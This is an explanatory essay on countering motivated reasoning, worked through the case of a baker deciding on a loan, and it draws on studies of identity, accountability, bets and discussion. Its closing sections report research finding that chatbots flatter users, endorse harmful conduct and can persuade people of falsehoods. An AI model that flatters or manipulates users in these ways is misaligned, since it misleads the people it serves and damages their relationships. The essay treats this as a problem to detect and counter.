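Reid Hoffman, in *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*, agrees that threatening people's identities makes them defensive, but replies that identity is an unavoidable part of life and that pretending otherwise doesn't solve the problem. The baker can't easily stop identifying as a baker while getting up at four every day to bake. Privately changing one's identity also wouldn't remove outside pressures. Kahan's barber would still lose customers over the petition even if he stopped thinking of himself as a conservative.

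In *The Scout Mindset*, Galef advises holding an identity lightly, which means treating a label as a description of one's present views that would stop applying if the views changed. Someone might replace "I'm a bakery owner" with "I run a bakery, and I'll go on doing it while it makes sense." Closing the shop would contradict the first description but not the second.

The identities at stake in a family quarrel are often less obvious than a person's occupation. The baker may have become "the brave one" and the sibling "the careful one", so that raising prices cautiously feels like defecting. The baker can loosen the hold of these roles by conceding small points that are plainly true, such as that the sign is hard to read, and noticing that nothing terrible happens. The baker could also state the sibling's case fairly, or the two could swap sides for an evening.

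Stanovich also advises people to distrust opinions that come as a set. Views on taxes, abortion and gun control have little logical connection, yet someone's opinion on one often predicts their opinions on the others. This suggests that people took many of these opinions from their party instead of working out each one separately.

The baker has a set as well. It holds that the rent is fair, the roadworks caused the bad months, the bread isn't too expensive, the hotel will keep ordering and the loan is affordable. Suppose each of these had an independent 60% chance of being true. All five would be true only about 8% of the time:

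0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

Some of the answers may share a real cause, so the set isn't proof of bias. For example, an excellent location could make the rent fair and the hotel happy. But a baker who can't name such a cause should pick the weakest of the five answers and check it without considering what the result would mean for the others.

The evidence for holding identities lightly is thin. Graham based his essay on watching people argue online. A commenter on *Keep Your Identity Fluid* reports that watching for emotional ties to groups loosened them, but that is one person's impression. Hubeny and colleagues showed that giving people a new identity, such as membership of "team France", slightly changed what they believed. Their experiments didn't test whether taking an identity away has the opposite effect, and an identity someone has held for years is likely to be harder to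 remove than a made-up one was to add.

### Using feelings without obeying them

One objection to all these methods is that feelings carry information. A baker may dread looking at the February accounts after half-noticing that fewer regulars came in and that the flour bill was high. A baker who calms down too quickly might miss that useful warning. William James made a related point when he argued that people who care about a question often investigate it better than people who don't.

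A feeling is evidence that something bad is true only if it comes more often when the bad thing is true than when it isn't. Suppose a baker feels dread before 60% of the months that end in a loss and 30% of those that end in a profit. The Bayes factor for dread is 2, so a baker who thought a loss and a profit were equally likely should raise the estimated chance of a loss from 50% to 67%. If the baker feels dread before 90% of both kinds of month, the Bayes factor is 1 and the dread carries no information, however unpleasant it is.

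The baker can find out which is closer to the truth by rating the dread from 0 to 10 each month before opening the accounts, then writing the actual profit next to the rating. This also gets the baker to open the accounts every month. A year of ratings gives only twelve comparisons, enough to reveal a strong connection between dread and profit but not a weak one.

If the baker's dread comes from the missing regulars, and the baker has already lowered the forecast because of them, lowering it again because of the dread would count the same evidence twice. It is better to look for the cause of the dread first. If the baker can find it, the cause can go into the forecast and the feeling can be left out. Otherwise, a small adjustment for the dread is reasonable if past ratings support it.

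Feelings are more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting what the check will find. Dread before opening a letter is a good reason to open it today, and a rush of relief on finding an excuse for a bad month is a good reason to check the excuse, but neither feeling settles what the letter says or whether the excuse is true. A baker who feels strongly about a decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing for a second oven or giving notice on the lease, can usually wait a few days and see whether the decision still looks right.

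The baker's feelings are, however, the main evidence of whether the baker wants to spend the next ten years running the shop. If planning for closure brings relief and planning for success brings gloom, the baker may not want to keep it, which neither the accounts nor a forecast of the shop's survival could show. But these feelings are not evidence that the shop will fail. The baker might prefer to sell even if the shop has an 80% chance of surviving.

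## Methods that use other people, money and machines

In most of the methods so far, only the baker judges the baker's own reasoning, which may be the hardest way to reduce bias. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and avoid being misled. If so, people should reason better in conversation than alone.

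### Why other people make better critics

According to the "argumentative theory", listeners who don't fully trust a speaker want reasons, so the speaker has to give some to convince them. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier therefore predicts that people making a case will look for support and settle for the first argument that seems good enough. When they judge someone else's case, they will be harder to satisfy, but they will accept a strong argument even if it is unwelcome.

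Settling for a weak argument can save effort when someone else is there to answer it. If the baker says that a second oven would pay for itself because of the Saturday queue, the sibling may reply that people are waiting to pay, not waiting for bread. The baker then has to answer only that objection, rather than think of every possible one in advance. But a baker who reasons alone hears no objection, and so settles for the weak argument.

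*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory by tricking people into judging their own arguments. The researchers gave 237 Americans five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else. For one problem, the explanation was their own, and the researchers falsely told them they had originally given a different answer.

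About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the 108 in the analysis who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were not dismissing whatever a stranger said. In a second experiment, 58% rejected their own argument.

The people who missed the switch had done worse on the problems, and a writer for Discover suggests some may not have been paying much attention. They also had no stake in the answers. The experiment shows that people can find faults in an argument once they think it is someone else's, but not that they would do so if their savings were at stake.

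Mercier reports that on puzzles with a provable answer, like the one about the loaf and the bun, one person with the right answer nearly always convinces the rest of the group. Discussion also improves forecasts and medical diagnoses, but by much less, probably because nobody can prove that a forecast is right. The baker's question is more like a forecast than a puzzle, so discussion would probably help less with it.

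The claim that people judge others' arguments fairly seems to conflict with the death penalty study, in which people gave higher ratings to research that supported their views. Mercier replies that people do evaluate an unwelcome argument fairly at first, but then think of objections that nobody is there to answer. In support, Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. But Mercier also says it is an open question whether prior beliefs bias the first evaluation.

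Hearing the other side isn't always enough either. The university debaters listened to an hour of opposing arguments and didn't clearly move closer together. Mercier thinks discussion works only when people share some incentive to find the right answer, and the debaters were trying to win. The baker and the sibling both want to protect their parent's savings, so they have a better reason to listen to each other about the loan than about which of them was right at first.

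### When everyone already agrees

When people discuss something they already agree on, they pile up arguments for it without examining them closely, and sometimes end up with more extreme opinions. If the baker avoids the sibling and turns to the more pleasant company of a forum of independent bakers who left secure jobs to open shops, they will probably offer many good reasons for having done so.

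Agreement in such a group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some members have copied their opinions from others. Suppose the baker thinks the oven is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment. Three relatives then say it is a good one. Each independent opinion doubles the odds (a Bayes factor of 2), so if the three reached their opinions separately, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If an aunt studied the figures and the other two took her word for it, the three opinions count as one, and the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

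An opinion can also come back to the person who started it. The baker tells a supplier that the oven is a safe investment, the supplier repeats this to the café owner, and the café owner tells the baker that people in the trade think well of the plan. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that when people could see each other's guesses about factual questions, their guesses moved closer together and they became more confident in them, but the guesses didn't become more accurate overall.

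*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* recommends giving two estimates. One is "my own view", which is for sharing, and the other takes other people's opinions into account and is for making decisions. This avoids double-counting without wasting what other people know.

Suppose the baker, the sibling and the accountant all start at even odds and look at different evidence. The baker's evidence favours survival by 4 to 1, the sibling's favours failure by 4 to 1, and the accountant's favours failure by 2 to 1. Together, they give odds of survival of:

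4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2

That is a 33% chance. But if the accountant has already spoken to the sibling and reports a combined view of 1 to 8, the baker will count the sibling's evidence twice:

4 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/8

The chance of survival then falls to 11%, although nobody has learned anything new.

People can't completely separate their own view from what they have heard, and few try. It helps if they write down an estimate before they talk. The three will also have some evidence in common, such as the rent, so they should ask each other where their estimates came from before multiplying anything.

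### Answering to someone

People who know they will have to explain a judgement can think more carefully, but they can also become more defensive. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions, and the other half did so afterwards.

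The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed would score 1. Someone who thought some crimes called for it, but worried about executing the innocent, would score 3.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Thoughts written before stating an opinion | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
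| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they hadn't yet stated an opinion and didn't know what their listener believed. They seem to have prepared for objections from any side. Once they had stated an opinion, having to justify it made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons they had been right.

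People who knew their listener's views and had not yet committed to a position tended to move towards those views. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when they were accountable to nobody. The thoughts they had written down in private shifted too, so this wasn't only politeness.

The benefit was modest, since even the best group averaged only about 2. Complex thinking, like "wise reasoning", isn't necessarily accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues cite other experiments in which accountability reduced overconfidence and made people more willing to revise a first impression.

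Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy, is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience asks how they reached their judgement rather than only rewarding or punishing the result. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) describe other conditions in which accountability has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

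It also matters what people have to justify. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues on an American energy law. People who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, while people who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered much like those who expected to justify nothing. If a friend asks the baker "Why do you believe in this shop?", the baker may defend the shop instead of examining the loan.

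Outside the laboratory, the people someone answers to often have obvious preferences. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasise what their key audiences would find acceptable over the most accurate information. The parent who may lend the savings has good reason to ask questions, but if the parent plainly hopes to help, the baker will be tempted to give reasons for accepting the money.

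Accountability can also lower people's opinions of themselves. In research by Constantine Sedikides and colleagues, people who expected to defend their self-ratings to someone else rated themselves less favorably. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports that this happened because they paid more attention to their weaknesses. That attention might help a baker who never considers underpricing as a cause of the losses, but it could make an anxious baker too gloomy.

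For the loan, the baker could do the following:

1. Choose someone who knows small businesses and has not given an opinion, such as a retired café owner.
2. Arrange the meeting before deciding, and before telling the family what the decision will be.
3. Ask the café owner to say nothing about the loan until the end.
4. Explain how the forecast was made, including which figures the baker left out.
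5. Write down any question the baker could not answer, and find the answer before deciding.

The sibling is the wrong person for this, because the baker knows what the sibling thinks and has spent a year defending the opposite.

### Arguing the other side's case

The sibling is more useful for checking whether the baker understands the case against the shop. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version of this check, which he called the ideological Turing test. To pass, a person has to state their opponents' view so well that observers can't tell them from someone who holds it.

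The baker could write half a page on why the shop will fail, and the sibling half a page on why it will survive. Each then corrects the other's version until they would be happy to sign it. If the baker writes "You think I can't run a business", the sibling may reply, "No, I think the rent is too high for that street", which the baker could check.

People rarely improve an opposing argument unprompted. According to Herd, the most committed and knowledgeable students in Taber and Lodge's study wrote more than six hostile thoughts about each opposing argument, but an average of only about 0.5 that improved it.

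Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* describes the nearest experimental test, in which people in the motorcyclist's lawsuit were asked to write the most convincing essay they could for the other side. Writing the essay did not make them significantly more likely to settle, and if anything, the gap between the two sides' predictions grew. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked better in the same lawsuit.

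Perhaps people wrote weak essays for the opposing side and came away reassured. Having an opponent correct the essay should help, but this experiment didn't test that, so there isn't much evidence for it. The baker should not treat an uncorrected essay as proof of having considered the other side.

### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

Scientists who disagree sometimes design a study together, a method that Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the total.

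Both of the original findings were partly right, which is not guaranteed. The participants don't always change their minds either, and Kahneman observed that people often find a new reason why an unwelcome result doesn't count. But both sides still help to produce the result, and other people can draw their own conclusions from it.

Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, also worked with Gary Klein, who admired it. Herd recounts that they agreed intuition is reliable when the surroundings follow stable patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters have both, but stock-pickers don't. By this standard, the baker, who has seen how thousands of batches turned out, should trust a feeling about dough more than a feeling about the shop's chances over five years.

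The baker and the sibling could use the method to settle part of their own dispute:

1. Write down one thing they expect to turn out differently. If the baker blames the roadworks and the sibling thinks customers have lost interest, they should disagree about sales after the roadworks end.
2. Each predict a figure. The baker might expect £2,700 a week and the sibling £2,300.
3. Agree in advance what the result will mean. For example, average sales above £2,600 over eight weeks would count in favour of the baker's explanation, and sales below £2,400 in favour of the sibling's.
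4. Ask the accountant to calculate the average.
5. Write a short statement of what they now agree on and what they still dispute.

They should say at the start that a result between £2,400 and £2,600 would settle little. Otherwise, each will be tempted to claim it as support for their own side.

### Paying people to be accurate

In several experiments described earlier, paying people for accuracy did little to reduce bias. Political news is a partial exception. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. When people could earn a small payment for correct answers, the partisan bias in their judgements fell by about 30%, mainly because they became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party.

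In one condition, the researchers paid people to pick out headlines that their political allies would like. This made them worse at judging whether headlines were accurate, even though nobody had asked them to believe anything false. The result suggests that thinking about what will please one's own side can interfere with judging what is true. The baker's judgement may also suffer after an evening spent choosing good news to post on the shop's page.

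Researchers disagree about what such payments change. People may sincerely believe the partisan answer until money makes them think harder. Or they may already know it is wrong and give it to show support for their side, in which case the payment changes only what they say.

John Bullock and colleagues found support for the second explanation in 2015. Small payments for correct answers greatly reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. The differences shrank further when people could also earn money for admitting they didn't know. Many had apparently been giving confident answers to questions they knew they couldn't answer.

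Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reached a different conclusion in 2021. They found that much of the partisan gap remained even when people were paid for correct answers, and that people who could look for information still preferred sources that favoured their own side. They probably weren't choosing those sources just to cheer for their party, since a wrong answer lost them money. Thaler's participants were also paid for accuracy, and they too moved towards their party's answer when they could guess again.

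Both explanations are probably right about some answers. A baker who tells the family that the shop is "95% certain" to survive, but privately plans on 70%, is cheering. Money could get the baker to say 70%, but if the accounts justify only 40%, it might not correct the remaining 30-point error.

### How a private bet could help

A bet can help the baker tell a public claim from a private belief. Suppose the baker says the shop has an 80% chance of being open in two years. The baker can imagine choosing between £100 if the shop is open then and £100 in two years if they draw a red marble from a bag that is 80% red. A baker who clearly prefers the bag probably doesn't believe the 80%. They can then lower the share of red marbles until the two options seem equally attractive, and use that share as a more honest estimate.

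This test has a flaw for someone who owns the shop. £100 would be worth more to the baker after losing the business, and only the bag can pay out then. A baker who sincerely believes the 80% might therefore slightly prefer the bag. The problem is smaller with small prizes and shorter forecasts, such as next month's sales, where the result won't change how much the baker needs the money.

A real bet adds a record and a small penalty for exaggeration. At the start of each month, the baker writes down the probability, p, that weekly sales will average at least £2,500, and gives it to a friend. When the month ends, the baker pays the friend:

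- £10 × (1 − p)² if sales reach £2,500
- £10 × p² if they don't

A baker who writes 80% pays 40p if sales reach the target and £6.40 if they don't. If the baker thinks the chance is 60%, writing 80% costs an average of £2.80, while writing 60% costs £2.40. With this formula, people always expect to pay least by stating what they believe.

The payments also show whether those beliefs are too hopeful. If the baker writes 80% every month and sales reach the target in only six of the twelve months, the baker pays £40.80 for the year. Writing 50% every month would have cost £30. The difference is too small to hurt, but the baker will also have a written record of all twelve forecasts, so nobody can later remember them as more modest than they were.

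The bet should stay private. If the whole family knows about it, the baker may name a high number to show confidence and be happy to lose a few pounds doing so. The sibling is also a bad choice of betting partner, because losing money to the sibling would make each month's sales part of their quarrel.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The baker could also ask an AI chatbot, which is available at four in the morning and has no history with the sibling. But chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate answers higher when they agree with them.

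*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers from 11 leading AI models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. This included cases where users described deceiving or harming someone.

The researchers then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A baker who describes the quarrel to a flattering chatbot may enjoy the conversation and then be less likely to phone the sibling.

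Cheng and colleagues described the same moral conflict to chatbots from each person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the chatbots told both people that they were not in the wrong. If the sibling also asks a chatbot about the quarrel, both people may get an apparently independent opinion in their own favour.

Sycophancy also affects opinions about the wider world. In 2025, Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which people discussed politics with chatbots. Chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Their opinions changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An answer without compliments can therefore still be sycophantic, for example if it lists six reasons to buy the oven and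 one against.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

A chatbot told to argue against a firmly held belief can make people reconsider it. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

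The chatbot could answer each person's own reasons, which general debunking articles can't do. In follow-up research, the conversations stopped working when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without facts and evidence. They worked about as well whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a human expert. This fits Mercier's view that people will respond to good arguments if someone deals with their objections. It also suggests that strong beliefs are sometimes more open to evidence than theories of motivated reasoning imply.

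But chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In a 2026 study, Costello and others found that a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory increased people's belief in it about as much as a chatbot arguing against the theory reduced it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in 2025 and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Being persuaded by a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true.

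To use the method, the baker can give a chatbot a specific belief, such as "Trade will pick up by spring", and the reasons for it, then ask for the best evidence against each reason. A chatbot can draw on a large public record about conspiracy theories, but there is no such record of why people stopped buying rye bread, so the baker will have to supply the sales figures and check any claim about the local trade.

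### What chatbots get wrong about people

A baker might also ask a chatbot to take the bias out of, say, an angry message from the sibling. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested a similar idea on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. An AI model replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The changes had no detectable effect on how 176 Republicans rated the headlines.

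The researchers then had the same model simulate each Republican, using details such as age, race and strength of conservative identity. These simulated readers trusted the milder headlines 0.27 points more on a seven-point scale. Five other models also predicted a benefit that the real readers had not shown.

Rewriting the headlines more thoroughly worked better. One had called a policy "a license to discriminate", and the new version said that critics viewed it as permitting discrimination. Real conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more, and simulated conservatives trusted them 0.54 points more. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that the changes would put liberals off, and all six wrongly predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side.

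A rewritten headline that readers trust isn't necessarily more accurate than the original, and in 38% of checks, people thought the rewriting had changed a factual claim. If the baker asks for a calmer version of the sibling's message, the chatbot might turn "You can't afford the rent" into "There are some concerns about costs." This is easier to read, but it leaves out the warning about the rent. The baker should keep the original and not ask the chatbot how the sibling would feel about the new version.

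Pate and colleagues found further reason to doubt such predictions when they ran ten models through four studies of political motivated reasoning that had originally involved 8,558 people. They gave the models the same information, arguments and instructions as the people, but mostly didn't give them a personality to imitate. None of the models' answers closely followed the human pattern, and several models declined to answer so often that the researchers couldn't make some comparisons.

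Chatbots can still be biased. Even if a model has no party to defend, it may lean towards whatever its user seems to believe. Pate and colleagues also found that models' ratings of arguments did not always match the opinions they gave on the policy. A chatbot could rate the case against the loan as stronger and still recommend borrowing, so the baker should ask for both a rating and a recommendation and check whether they match. Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently.

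### Wording that hides the asker's side

A chatbot is less likely to give people the answer they want if it can't tell which answer that is. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Magda Dubois and colleagues found that models were much more sycophantic when people made statements than when they asked questions. Sycophancy also increased as people sounded more certain, and when they wrote from their own point of view, as in "I believe". Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

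| Wording that shows the baker's side | Wording that hides it |
|---|---|
| "I'm about to borrow for a second oven. It's a good time to expand, isn't it?" | "A bakery could borrow £30,000 for a second oven. What would have to be true for this to pay?" |
| "My sibling is being negative about the rent again." | "Two people disagree about whether a shop can afford its rent. Which of these arguments has the weaker evidence, A or B?" |
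| "I'm sure the roadworks caused the bad months." | "What could explain a 15% fall in a bakery's sales, and what evidence would distinguish the explanations?" |

Writing about "a bakery" also resembles giving advice to a friend, but the purpose here is to hide the baker's hopes from the chatbot. What the baker writes can still reveal them. If argument A runs to a page and argument B is one half-hearted sentence, the chatbot can probably infer who wrote them. The baker should give the complete sales figures and let the sibling write argument B.

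The baker can check for sycophancy by asking twice in separate conversations, with the chatbot's memory of past chats turned off. The baker writes first as the owner who wants to borrow, then as a relative who opposes the loan, and gives the same figures both times. If the chatbot favours the loan in the first conversation and opposes it in the second, its advice depends on who is asking.

Suppose that when a baker's question sounds hopeful, the chatbot recommends borrowing in 90% of cases where it is wise and 80% of cases where it isn't. The Bayes factor for that advice is only 1.125, so a baker who started at even odds should become 53% confident that borrowing is wise. Suppose that when the question is worded neutrally, the figures are 70% and 35%. The Bayes factor is then 2, and the same advice should raise the baker's confidence to 67%. With neutral wording, the chatbot is less likely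 to recommend borrowing, but its recommendation is stronger evidence that borrowing is wise.

Getting the same answer both times doesn't prove that it is right, because both conversations used the same figures and the same model. Asking ten more times would mostly repeat one opinion. The baker would learn more by taking the chatbot's main objection to the accountant, who can check it against the shop's actual costs.
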